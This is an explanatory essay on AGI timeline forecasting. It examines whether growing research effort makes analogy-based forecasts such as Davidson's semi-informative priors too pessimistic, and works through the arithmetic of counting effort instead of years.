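# Will rising research effort bring AGI sooner than analogies with past technologies suggest?

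## What is the argument, and which forecasts does it concern?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Building it has been a central aim of AI research since the field began at Dartmouth in 1956. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters use very different methods. Some study how engineers build AI systems and estimate what is still missing. Others reason by analogy, estimating when AGI will arrive from how long comparable technologies took to develop or how often such developments happen.

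A common objection to analogies with past technologies is that as AI becomes more valuable, companies and governments put more researchers, money and computing power into it, so AGI should come sooner than the record of other fields suggests. This argument combines several claims, each of which could be wrong even if the others are right, and it applies to fewer forecasts than one might think.

### The basic terms

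The definition of AGI above follows Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The definition covers a collection of narrower systems working together as well as a single program. Some sources use "high-level machine intelligence" or "transformative AI" for related milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a higher bar than AGI because "every task" includes physical work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did.

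An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI first exists. Forecasters often summarize it by the year in which the probability reaches 50%. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, that the combined answers to the 2023 survey put that year at 2047 for high-level machine intelligence but at 2116 for the full automation of labor. So when two forecasts lie far apart, they may be about different events, even if their methods are sound. Sarma and colleagues separate the date a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide use and its effects on society. The argument about research effort concerns the date the capability first exists.

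A "shorter" timeline puts more probability on early dates. The year by which AGI becomes 50% likely does not determine how much, because two timelines can share that year and still give very different probabilities of AGI within the next ten years.

Research effort means the inputs to AI research: researchers, money, computing power for experiments and training, and the work of AI systems. These inputs can grow at different rates. A laboratory can double its computing power without hiring anyone, and falling hardware prices let it run more computation on a flat budget. A forecaster therefore learns little from the claim that effort is growing fast without knowing which input is growing.

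### Which forecasts rest on analogy

A reference class is the set of past developments with which a forecaster compares AGI. It might contain the ambitious goals of other scientific fields, or the few technologies that transformed work and society. Forecasting from such a class is called the "outside view", a term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The "inside view" means working out the steps to AGI and estimating how long each will take.

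Davidson explains the outside view with a thought experiment in which someone goes into isolation in 1956 and then receives one message a year. Each message gives the number of researchers working on AI, the amount of computation they used, and the news that nobody has built AGI yet. The person must estimate the probability of AGI by some later date. They know nothing about neural networks or chatbots, so they have to rely on what happened to other ambitious projects. But they also have the figures on effort, and the objection is aimed at forecasters who ignore those figures.

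A 2023 review of AI timelines by the research group Epoch AI covered five explicit models and classed three as outside-view. One is Davidson's. In another, researchers counted past discoveries in AI, fitted a straight line to those made since 1945, and extended it to the number they thought AGI might need. The third builds on work by the economist Robin Hanson, who treats economic history as a series of jumps to new and much better modes of production. It measures the gap between jumps by how many times the economy doubled.

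The objection applies to the three forecasts to different degrees. It applies most to the straight-line forecast, which assumes that discoveries arrive at the same rate however many people are looking for them. Epoch AI notes that this assumption is pessimistic if more investment speeds up discovery, and optimistic if researchers have already made the easy discoveries. The objection applies less to the model based on economic doublings. That model measures time by economic growth instead of years, so a faster economy brings the forecast date forward, though effort in AI could still grow faster than the economy as a whole.

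The argument mostly doesn't apply to inside-view models. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, uses estimates of the computation that nature needed to produce human intelligence to forecast when developers could afford to train a comparable system. The forecast already includes growth through better algorithms, cheaper hardware and greater willingness to spend, though a critic could argue that Cotra's growth rates are too low.

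The argument applies to surveys and prediction markets only to the extent that participants reasoned by analogy with past technologies. These forecasts are harder to classify because they have no explicit model, so an outsider cannot tell whether participants allowed for rising research effort.

Sarma and colleagues raise a more basic concern, that historical analogies are of limited value because AGI is unprecedented. If no reference class fits, that is no reason to expect AGI earlier than the analogies imply, since it could just as well come later. The argument about effort instead accepts the comparison with past technologies and says that AI is getting more resources than those technologies did.

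### The argument in four steps

1. Analogy-based models assume that AI receives the research effort typical of past fields.
2. AI's growing economic value draws more researchers, money and compute (computation, measured in floating-point operations) into AI research.
3. More research effort brings AGI closer.
4. So analogy-based models give too low a probability of early AGI.

A search party shows how the steps fit together. Suppose that, in past searches, a party of ten had a 10% chance of finding a missing hiker in each hour. A forecaster using those records would put the chance of success within four hours at 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Now suppose the party doubles every hour, from 10 people to 20, 40 and then 80. Ten people would need fifteen hours to do as much searching as this party does in four. If the extra searching is as productive as before, the chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%.

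The forecast from the records was much too low, but only under certain conditions. If the parties in the records had also doubled every hour, their success rate would already reflect that growth and would need no correction. If the newcomers mostly walked over ground that others had already covered, the chance of success would be nearer 34%. If the party stopped growing after its first doubling, the chance would be 52%.

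**Premise 1** roughly describes the first stage of Davidson's method. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter companion piece, explains that this stage ignores the actual size of the AI research effort and treats it as typical of a field in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A second stage then raises the probability because the inputs to AI research are growing quickly, so quoting the first stage against Davidson repeats a correction that Davidson has already made. Treating effort as typical also doesn't mean treating it as constant, since other fields grew too. Testing this premise means checking whether the analogies, and the trends that forecasters extrapolate, already include rising effort.

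**Premise 2** depends on several conditions. AI has to earn money, or investors have to expect that it will. Some of the revenue or investment has to go into research rather than serving existing customers, and there have to be people to hire and chips to buy. Assessing the premise requires asking whether economic success raises research effort and how fast that effort has grown. A further question is what happens to the forecast if the growth stops.

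Hardly anyone would deny **premise 3**. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), a theoretical paper on competing firms, more resources per firm always bring the expected arrival of AGI forward. This is weak support, however, because the model assumes that resources spent on speed raise a firm's chance of getting there first. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue more carefully that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, could greatly shorten the time to AGI once the problem is understood well enough for a clear roadmap to exist. Before then, a large budget would presumably help less, because it would be less clear what to spend it on. The premise doesn't say how much progress extra research effort produces, and the argument depends on that amount. If doubling the effort brought AGI forward by a month, the premise would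 be true but would make almost no difference to anyone's forecast.

**Step 4** is the conclusion, and it follows only if effort grows faster than the model already allows for and the extra effort is productive enough to matter. A forecaster can test the size of the effect directly by counting effort instead of years and seeing how the estimate changes. How well forecasts have done since then is a rougher check.

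### What exactly is too low?

The argument claims that a model gives too low a probability of AGI by a given date, and so too late an expected date. Saying that the model "underestimates" AGI, or "underestimates AI timelines", is ambiguous because it could also mean that the expected date is too early. In the search party example, a forecaster using the old records would expect the chance of success to pass 50% in the seventh hour. Because the party is doubling, it passes 50% in the third, so the forecaster has underestimated the probability and overestimated the wait.

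"Expected date" is best read loosely here, or as the year by which the probability of AGI reaches 50%. Davidson assigns some probability to AGI being impossible. A model that does this has no average arrival date, and it has no 50% year either if the total probability never gets that high. Comparing the probability of AGI by a fixed year, such as 2040, is safer because that probability is always defined.

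The argument also does not imply that AGI is more likely to arrive eventually. Extra effort could shift probability from the 2080s to the 2030s without changing the total.

Whether Davidson's probabilities are too low depends on what evidence they are meant to reflect. Davidson offers them as reasonable degrees of belief given limited evidence, and deliberately leaves out how capable current AI systems are and how quickly they are improving. A reader who thinks the estimates are too low because of what AI can do now may well be right, but that is a different argument. The argument about research effort is based on inputs rather than results, so it would apply even to someone who had never seen an AI system at work.

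### Three claims about effort

Premise 2 can stand for any of three claims, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that research effort has grown fast. This is about the past, so anyone can check it against counts of researchers, budgets and computation. Its effect on the forecast is less clear, because fast growth suggests that much more effort is coming, but also means that a lot of effort has already failed to produce AGI, which is some evidence that the problem is hard.

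A bolder claim is that the growth rate of research effort will itself increase. A forecaster who extends the present growth rate has already accounted for past growth, so only an increase in that rate would call for a further correction. In the search example, the search party would go from doubling every hour to doubling every half hour. Rising economic value might cause such an acceleration, but it might also be what has sustained the current rate, in which case adding it again would count it twice.

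The third claim is that AI systems will themselves supply research effort, as they already do to some extent. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that AI companies were already using AI systems to write code, analyze papers and generate training data, and says that future systems may be able to handle the whole development cycle. By February 2026, as Sarma and colleagues record, OpenAI was describing one of its new models as "instrumental in creating itself". This effort does not depend on how many people a company can recruit. It also grows with the technology, because a better AI system can do more of the research that leads to the next one. The history of other fields offers no obvious guide to that kind of growth.

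Some of the strongest claims about research by AI, though, concern what happens after AGI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. Such AI would already be AGI, or close to it. Research by AI can bring AGI sooner only if weaker systems speed up the work before then, and a record budget for data centers is not evidence for or against such a speedup.

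## How do analogy-based models estimate when AGI will arrive?

The simplest forecast by analogy uses only how long researchers have tried to build AGI without success. The mathematics comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100% even after three mornings, which is too few to justify certainty.

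Laplace's rule of succession treats each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, p. It starts by assuming that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the estimate for the first trial is 50%. Each result then shifts weight toward the values of p that fit it. After t trials with s successes, the estimate for the next trial is (s + 1)/(t + 2), which is the ordinary success rate with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added. For example, after three sunrises in three days, the estimated chance of a sunrise on the fourth day is 4/5.

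No year so far has produced AGI. Davidson starts counting from the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, which gives 64 failed years by the end of 2020 and a 1/66 (1.5%) chance of AGI in 2021. Each further failure lowers the next year's chance slightly, to 1/67, then 1/68. The probability that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, so the rule gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

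Davidson calculates this figure to reject it. Someone using the rule in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI at 50% in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is absurdly high for an ambitious research project. The estimate is still too high in 2020 because the rule lowers it only in response to years of failure. A forecaster who began with a lower probability would also have had a lower estimate in 2020.

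The rule's early predictions also depend on the length of each trial. With one-month trials, the chance of AGI within ten years of 1956 rises from 91% to 99%, and with two-year trials it falls to 83%, although nothing about AI has changed. For forecasts made in 2020, trial length makes almost no difference (monthly trials still give a 20% chance of AGI by 2036), so the starting figure of 50% is the more serious problem.

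### Letting some knowledge in

A prior is what a forecaster believes before looking at the evidence. Laplace's is "uninformative", since it uses no knowledge of the subject. Davidson's "semi-informative" priors also draw on the record of comparable projects. The framework still treats AGI as the outcome of a run of trials with a constant, unknown chance of success, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide, explains. But the forecaster now chooses four inputs that were fixed in the calculation above:

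- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failures. Laplace's rule puts it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how firmly the forecaster holds to that starting estimate. The name comes from the imaginary observations. Someone who starts with one virtual success and 299 virtual failures has a first-trial probability of 1/300.
- The start date is when failures begin to count as evidence.
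- The trial is the unit of effort, here one calendar year of sustained research. If the field gave up, the trials would stop. A trial can also be a percentage rise in researcher-years or compute.

After a run of failures, the estimate is

E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

Here p is the unknown chance that any one trial succeeds, and E(p) is the forecaster's current estimate of it, which is also the probability that the next trial succeeds. N is the reciprocal of the first trial's probability of success, so N is 300 if that probability is 1/300. The variable n is the number of failed trials since the start date, and v is the number of virtual successes. Setting N = 2 and v = 1 gives Laplace's rule again. The starting distribution over p is a beta distribution with parameters v and v(N − 1), and each failure adds one to the second parameter.

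Both terms in the denominator lower the estimated chance of success. N reflects how hard the project looked before anyone started, and n/v reflects the failures since. To show how they interact, Davidson imagines a traveler who has seen ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveler first put the daily chance of rain at 1/2, the estimate falls to 1/12. If the first estimate was 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, because someone who expects rain to be rare learns little from ten days without it. For the same reason, decades without AGI should change a forecaster's estimate much less if they expected a long wait than if they expected quick success.

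Davidson chooses v by considering which updates seem sensible. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. With v = 0.1, fifty failures cut the estimate to 1/600, which is an overreaction because fifty failures in a row are unsurprising when the yearly chance is 1%. With v = 10, even a hundred failures lower it only to 1/110, although a run that long had just a 37% chance. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Setting v = 1 is convenient because, if the first-trial probability is 1/N, the probability of success reaches 50% after N − 1 trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then means an even chance of success within 299 years of starting.

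### What the reference classes imply

The remaining input, the first-trial probability, affects the forecast most. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes and calls the arguments from all of them "fairly weak". The table's chances of AGI by 2036 assume one virtual success and a start in 1956.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
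| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4% and 12% | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or on stricter assumptions below 1/300 | Below 9%, or below 4% | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat informative |
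| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% | Least informative |

The estimates for ambitious technologies come from a supplement to the report, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, which lists scientific and technological successes with rough start and end dates. Physicists went from not knowing about electrons in 1895 to the standard model of particle physics by 1970. Nuclear weapons were developed between 1930 and 1945, and steam engines went from the first commercial model in 1712 to supplying 80% of US power by 1860. The listed successes took 78 years on average, which suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. An optimist who thinks AGI resembles the faster cases could choose 1/50.

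The conservative figure of 1/300 allows for the possibility that AGI is harder because it is an unusually ambitious goal, or because it will take the form of thousands of specialized systems, which could require several distinct breakthroughs. Fields might also do better when they explore freely than when they pursue a target set in advance. The list contains only successes, and Davidson cuts the estimate by a factor of three for that reason alone. The lower bound of 1/3000 reflects a judgment that anything smaller would be overconfident, because it would give AGI less than about a 3% chance in a century of sustained research.

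The dates also deserve some suspicion. AGI was an announced goal from the start, but many of the entries measure how far a field progressed in a certain time rather than how long it took to reach a goal it had announced. For example, nobody in 1895 was trying to build the standard model, and the first steam engine makers were not working toward a share of American power.

The technologies under development in 2020 provide a check on the method, because if every ambitious project had a high first-trial probability, we should expect many transformative inventions soon. Davidson supposes that scientific fields were pursuing ten such technologies and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade. If each had a first-trial probability of 1/100 and, like AI, 64 failed years behind it, the expected number of successes in the next ten years would be about 0.6. With a first-trial probability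 of 1/300, it would be about 0.27. So the first-trial probability should be no higher than roughly 1/100. Davidson considers this check highly relevant in principle but puts little trust in the exact numbers, since they depend on which projects count.

Davidson uses the class of transformative developments to quantify a common doubt about AGI, that anything with such large effects must be unlikely. He assumes that history contains two such events and that their probability in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, so a modern year counts for much more than an ancient one. The resulting annual probability, 1/130, is an upper bound for AGI, because AGI can't be more likely than a transformative development of any kind. But two events are very little evidence, and Davidson acknowledges that there may be no real precedent.

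Of the analogies, mathematical conjectures offer the best data but have the weakest connection to AGI. The research group AI Impacts collected notable conjectures without selecting them for difficulty and found that an unsolved one had about a 1/170 chance of being settled in the next year. Davidson gives this figure little weight because proving a theorem may have little in common with building a general-purpose machine.

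Davidson combines the four classes by judgment instead of a formula, and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 with a central value of 1/300. The central value matches the conservative estimate for ambitious technologies but is lower than both upper bounds and the figure for conjectures. Someone who accepted the class estimates without adjustment could therefore defend a number two or three times as high. Davidson says the true figure may be higher than 1/300.

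### The central forecast

With one virtual success, the probability of at least one success in the next k years is k/(N + n + k − 1). The yearly chances of failure cancel just as they did in Laplace's rule. For the central case, N is 300, n is 64 and k is 16:

16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379 = 4.2%

The chance of AGI arriving in 2021 alone is 1/364, or just under 0.3%. If a forecaster ignored all 64 years of failure, the sixteen-year probability would be 5.1%, so the failures lower the forecast by less than one percentage point. The forecast is low almost entirely because the first-trial probability is low. A first-trial probability of 1/1000 would reduce the forecast to 1.5%, and one of 1/100 would raise it to 8.9%.

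The model gives a 4% chance of AGI within sixteen years and a 50% chance by 2383, but it spreads probability very widely. As of 1956, it gives a 25% chance that AGI arrives within a century of research and a 20% chance that it takes more than 1,200 years.

Changing the start date within reason makes surprisingly little difference to the forecast. Some researchers might start counting in 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy computing power comparable to the brain's, on the view that earlier attempts had no chance. That raises the central forecast only to 4.8%. One could also start in 5000 BC, on the view that people have always tried to automate their work. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counts as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the forecast is about 3%. Without weighting, the forecast is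 0.2%, because a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year in the late twentieth century.

Changing the number of virtual successes from 1 to 0.5 also lowers the forecast only slightly, to 3.6%. Allowing for different start dates and numbers of virtual successes, Davidson gives a range of 1% to 10% for the calendar-year model.

### A simpler model with higher starting rates

Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), a 2021 project that mapped the debate over AI risk as a network of linked estimates, includes a simpler forecast of the same kind. It uses two reference classes with illustrative success rates: about 2.3% a year for ambitious science projects and about 0.7% a year for transformative events. The chance of success in a given year is

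P = 1/(Y + m)

where Y is the number of years of failure so far and m is the reciprocal of the starting rate. This is the semi-informative equation with one virtual success and different letters. For ambitious science projects m is about 43. In 2022, 66 years after Dartmouth, P is therefore 1/(66 + 43), or 0.9%.

For transformative events, m is about 143. Counting failed years from 1956 would give a probability of 1/209, or 0.5%, for 2022. MTAIR's illustrative figure for that year is lower, about 0.3%, which the formula gives if the count starts in the nineteenth century.

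MTAIR's starting rate for ambitious science is about seven times Davidson's central value. By 2022 its yearly chance of AGI is only about three times Davidson's, because the same failures lower a higher starting rate by a larger proportion. Over the sixteen years to 2036, MTAIR's rate would give about a 13% chance of AGI, compared with 4% for Davidson's. Both forecasts depend on an assumption about how often ambitious science succeeds, which the equations can't test.

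MTAIR also combines analogy with other methods, taking a weighted average of outside-view forecasts and inside-view estimates for particular routes to AGI. Users can adjust the weights, and those who think AI would already be disrupting the economy if AGI were close can also reduce the probability of very early dates.

### Objections to the method

The choice of reference classes is the easiest part of the method to criticize. Davidson picked these four because they produced usable numbers, and does not claim that they are the most relevant. Reviewers suggested others, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold. A forecaster who put AGI among the ancient ambitions would presumably get a far lower estimate. Davidson accepts that a reasonable person's estimate could differ by a factor of three in either direction,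 or more. Varying 1/300 by a factor of three either way gives forecasts for 2036 ranging from 1.6% to 8.9%.

The bias toward successes is harder to quantify. Davidson's factor-of-three cut is a guess because it isn't based on a matching list of failures. *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* gives two reasons to think the bias is limited. Researchers tend to abandon fields that are getting nowhere, so a long run of trials is a sign of promise. Most experts also consider AGI feasible, and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. These are decent reasons to doubt that AGI is a hopeless project, but they don't help much in estimating whether it will take fifty years or five hundred. A better test, which Davidson lists as future work, would be to collect the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and check how well the method would have predicted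 them.

A related worry is that the method would give a respectable probability to almost anything, even finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that such cases call for different inputs, since alchemy has a much earlier start date and a stronger case for being impossible, and no serious scientific field is working on it. This seems right, but it means that the estimate depends mostly on the judgments fed into the equation, so readers need to see them clearly. The economist Robin Hanson, one of the report's reviewers, raised this issue in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), contrasting papers that state their assumptions up front with papers that scatter them throughout, where readers have to search for them.

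A single percentage also doesn't show how much confidence to place in it. A person can assign a 50% chance to heads because they have tested a coin thousands of times or because they know nothing about it, and the two cases may call for different decisions. Giving a range of 1% to 10% helps, but readers still don't know how confident to be that the right answer lies within it.

The most important objection today is that the method leaves out evidence on AI capabilities. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term estimates too high, because the systems of the time were plainly far from AGI. The omission can also make them too low. With no AGI by the end of 2025, the central model has 69 failures and eleven years left until 2036, which gives a probability of 11/379, or 2.9%, that AGI arrives by then. That probability fell by almost a third during five years in which AI improved very quickly,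 although such progress was hardly a reason to think AGI by 2036 was becoming less likely.

Davidson replies that a prior is a starting point, which forecasters should adjust for whatever else they know. The starting point matters less when the other evidence is better. If Apple has announced the release date of an iPhone, for example, forecasters don't need a reference class to predict it. Evidence about AI capabilities is far less decisive, since people disagree about how far current systems are from AGI. But there is much more of it than there was in 2021, so there seems to be little reason for forecasters to stay close to a figure that leaves it all out.

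The remaining objection is that the model assumes a constant chance of success. It treats AGI as equally likely to appear in 1957 as in any later year, except that the forecaster grows more pessimistic over time. The first researchers could not have finished so soon, because too many earlier steps were missing. Davidson discusses the problem in a reply to two reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, and tests two alternatives. One requires several independent breakthroughs in any order, and the other requires them in sequence. Both make success in the early years very unlikely.

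The first alternative, which requires multiple breakthroughs, raises the forecast for 2036. Davidson keeps the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%, so probability removed from the 1950s and 1960s moves to later decades. The central forecast rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required breakthroughs and to 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring the breakthroughs in sequence has a similar but stronger effect. In the online discussion of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, someone replying to a critic of the constant-chance assumption makes the same point, that the assumption has a fairly small effect and the forecast depends mostly on the first-trial probability.

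That defense depends on not knowing how many breakthroughs are left. Davidson calculates the probability of AGI by 2036 for a forecaster who does know, using Laplace's generous 50% starting chance for each breakthrough. If one breakthrough is still outstanding after 64 years, the probability is 20%. With two it is 4%, and with three it is 0.8%. These figures assume that the breakthroughs are entirely independent, so even solving 997 out of 1,000 would not raise the estimated chance of solving the last three. That assumption is too strict, since the same advance in methods or hardware can help with several problems at once. Still, a forecaster with good reason to think that several unrelated problems remain should estimate a probability well below 4%.

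Adding breakthroughs to the model changes when success becomes possible, but not how the model measures effort. Each calendar year still counts as one trial, whether a handful of people work on AI that year or tens of thousands do.

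## What happens to the estimate when effort is counted instead of years?

Counting effort instead of years roughly doubles the forecast. Davidson's central probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% when each calendar year counts as a trial, 8% when a trial is a given increase in researchers' work, and 15% when it is a given increase in the compute used to train the largest AI system. The objection is therefore right that counting years leaves something out. The correction is smaller than one might expect for a field growing more than twice as fast as research in general, because fast past growth also means that much effort has already failed to produce AGI.

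### Why a trial is a percentage

A researcher-year is one year of work by one researcher. Davidson defines a trial as a 1% rise in the field's total researcher-years, so the next trial takes 10 more researcher-years when the total is 1,000, and 1,000 more when the total is 100,000. The more obvious method would count each researcher-year as a trial, just as the search party example gave every hour of searching the same chance of success.

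Nobody knows whether AGI will take a hundred thousand researcher-years or a hundred million. Yet Davidson finds that if every researcher-year is assumed to have the same chance of success, almost all the probability falls within one or two orders of magnitude of total effort. If effort grows 11% a year, the total rises tenfold in about 22 years. Most of the probability would then fall within about two decades, which is far too confident a forecast when the difficulty of the problem is unknown.

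Under the equal-chance rule, failure also never lowers the estimate much. Each year of exponential growth adds a large share of all the work ever done, so even after a thousand years without AGI, the estimated chance of AGI in the next year would be as high as it had ever been.

A percentage count avoids both problems, and it allows for diminishing returns because each trial takes more work than the last. It also follows from a standard economic equation for research, provided that each 1% improvement in AI technology is equally likely to produce AGI. Davidson considered a compromise in which a trial is a 1% rise in the number of researchers working in a particular year. This allows for crowding within a year but not for easy discoveries running out over time. The compromise gave plausible results but had less theory behind it.

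The percentage count also has faults. It gives no extra weight to research spread over a longer period, although some work can't be sped up by adding people. Like the alternatives, it also leaves out what the field's growth may show about its progress. People may be joining AI research because the field is doing well. If so, their arrival is evidence that earlier work succeeded, in addition to increasing the amount of future work.

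If the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage rate, total researcher-years eventually grow at that rate too, and every year contains the same number of trials. Counting calendar years therefore gives the same answers as counting effort in a field that grows at some steady rate, and the question is what that rate should be.

### Only unusual growth moves the estimate

To convert the first-trial probability from years to effort, Davidson first chooses the growth rate of a typical research field. If AI research had grown at that rate, counting effort should give the same estimate as counting years, a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Faster growth in AI research raises the estimate, and slower growth lowers it.

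Davidson uses 4.3% a year as the typical growth rate of research effort, based on the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. For AI, Davidson prefers a rate of about 11%, based on the 2019 AI Index, which found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades.

Both growth rates are uncertain. The US average gives large fields more weight than small ones, and small fields may well grow faster. For AI, none of Davidson's sources directly counted researchers. Attendance at the largest conferences grew 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, while one count of AI publications grew only 3% a year over roughly the same period. These can't both be good measures of research effort, so it makes sense to test a wide range of growth rates.

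The arithmetic is simplest if a trial is the amount of growth that a typical field achieves in one year, a 4.3% rise in total effort. The first-trial probability then stays at 1/300. (Using 1% steps with a correspondingly lower starting probability gives the same answer.) AI research gets through about 11/4.3, or 2.56, of these trials each year. The 64 failed years to the end of 2020 become about 164 failed trials, and the sixteen years to 2036 become about 41 new ones. The formula from the calendar-year model then gives

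41/(300 + 164 + 41 − 1) = 41/504 = 8.1%

Dividing one growth rate by the other slightly overstates the number of trials, because growth compounds. The exact counts are 159 and 40, and the answer is still 8%.

Davidson repeats the calculation for growth rates from 3% to 21%, assuming each rate holds from 1956 to 2036. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036.

| Yearly growth of AI research | First-trial probability (calendar year) of 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/50 |
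|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted (calendar years) | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 3% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 11% |
| 7% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% | 14% |
| 11% | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% | 16% |
| 16% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% | 17% |
| 21% | 5.3% | 11% | 16% | 17% |

If AI grows at 3%, it is expanding more slowly than a typical field, and counting effort makes AGI look less likely than counting years does. The growth rate assumed for a typical field matters about as much as the rate assumed for AI. If typical fields grow at 8.6%, the high end of the range for individual fields in the US data, the central estimate falls from 7.9% to 5.1%. Davidson's preferred range for the researcher-year count is 2% to 15%.

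### Why steady growth has a ceiling

The estimates rise surprisingly slowly as growth gets faster. Between 11% and 21% growth, the number of trials per year almost doubles, but the central estimate goes only from 7.9% to 11%. Steady growth multiplies the failed trials by the same factor as the future ones. If that factor is m, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

16m/(299 + 80m)

As m increases, the 299 matters less and the result approaches 16/80, or 20%. No steady rate of growth can take the estimate above that, because the last sixteen of the eighty years from 1956 to 2036 contain a fifth of the trials however fast the field grows. Laplace's rule gave the same figure, since a very high first-trial probability leads to the same limit.

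Steady growth in research effort has the same effect on the forecast as a more optimistic starting estimate. Raising growth from 4.3% to 11% is equivalent to keeping the calendar-year count and raising the first-trial probability from 1/300 to about 1/118. That is a substantial increase, but the new probability is within the range of 1/1000 to 1/100 that Davidson already considered reasonable. The argument that AI research has always grown fast, on its own, supports an adjustment of about this size.

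### What acceleration does

An acceleration after 2020 adds future trials without adding any failures before 2020, so the ceiling no longer applies. Suppose that the number of researchers grows 11% a year until 2020 and 30% a year after that. Davidson gives no result for this case, but the model needs only a few more steps:

1. Call the total effort accumulated by the end of 2020 100 units. With 11% growth, the year 2020 supplied 100 − 100/1.11, or 9.9 of them.
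2. At 30% growth, researchers supply 12.9 units in 2021, 16.7 in 2022 and so on, up to 659 in 2036. The sixteen years add about 2,815 units.
3. Total effort in 2036 is therefore about 2,915 units, 29 times its level in 2020.
4. It takes 80 successive rises of 4.3% to multiply something by 29, so the period contains 80 trials.
5. With 159 failed trials before 2021, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 80/(300 + 159 + 80 − 1), or 14.9%.

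The next table compares this result with steady growth, using exact compounding and a first-trial probability of 1/300.

| Growth in the number of researchers | Failed trials by 2020 | New trials by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% throughout | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| 11% throughout | 159 | 40 | 8.0% |
| 30% throughout | 399 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 11% until 2020, then 30% | 159 | 80 | 14.9% |

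The last two rows have the same growth after 2020. The accelerating field gets the higher estimate, despite having fewer new trials, because it has far fewer past failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the acceleration would raise the estimate to 24%, a level that steady growth could never reach.

The accelerating field has only 80 new trials instead of 100 because total effort responds slowly to growth in annual effort. Hiring 30% more researchers in 2021 raises that year's work by 30%, but the total ever done by only 12.9%. The total's growth rate is about 20% a year in 2025 and doesn't get close to 30% until the mid-2030s. Without this lag, the estimate would be about 18%.

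For the same reason, a mild acceleration hardly changes the estimate. If growth rises from 11% to 16% in 2020, the central estimate is 9.7%, the same as for 16% growth throughout. Davidson discusses this case and concludes that slower past growth makes little difference. That conclusion is right for a change of this size, but it does not hold for a jump to 30%.

A jump to 30% annual growth is a demanding assumption, because it multiplies the number of researchers by 67 over sixteen years. According to one of Davidson's sources, 22,400 researchers published AI work in 2019, and 67 times that is about 1.5 million. Total effort would have to rise more than 200-million-fold to bring the chance of AGI by 2036 up to 50%, which hiring alone could not achieve. Within this model, rising effort can justify a high probability of early AGI only if most of the extra effort comes from something other than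 people.

Acceleration also reduces the effect of recent failures. With no AGI by the end of 2025, the estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 5.5% under steady 11% growth. If growth accelerates, it falls from 14.9% to 11.5%, a smaller proportional drop, because most of the new trials come in the 2030s.

Counting effort also makes the forecast more sensitive to the other inputs, because the calculation includes more failures. Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers Davidson's central researcher-year estimate from 7.9% to 5.8%, while counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises it to 10%. At the optimistic end, the same changes move the estimate from 15% to 9% and 25%, respectively. With calendar years, they moved the central forecast by less than a percentage point.

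### Counting compute

Researchers are only one input, and compute has grown much faster. Davidson's second measure of effort counts a trial as a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute used to develop a single AI system. The total used in all AI research would be a better measure, but it is harder to find out and forecast.

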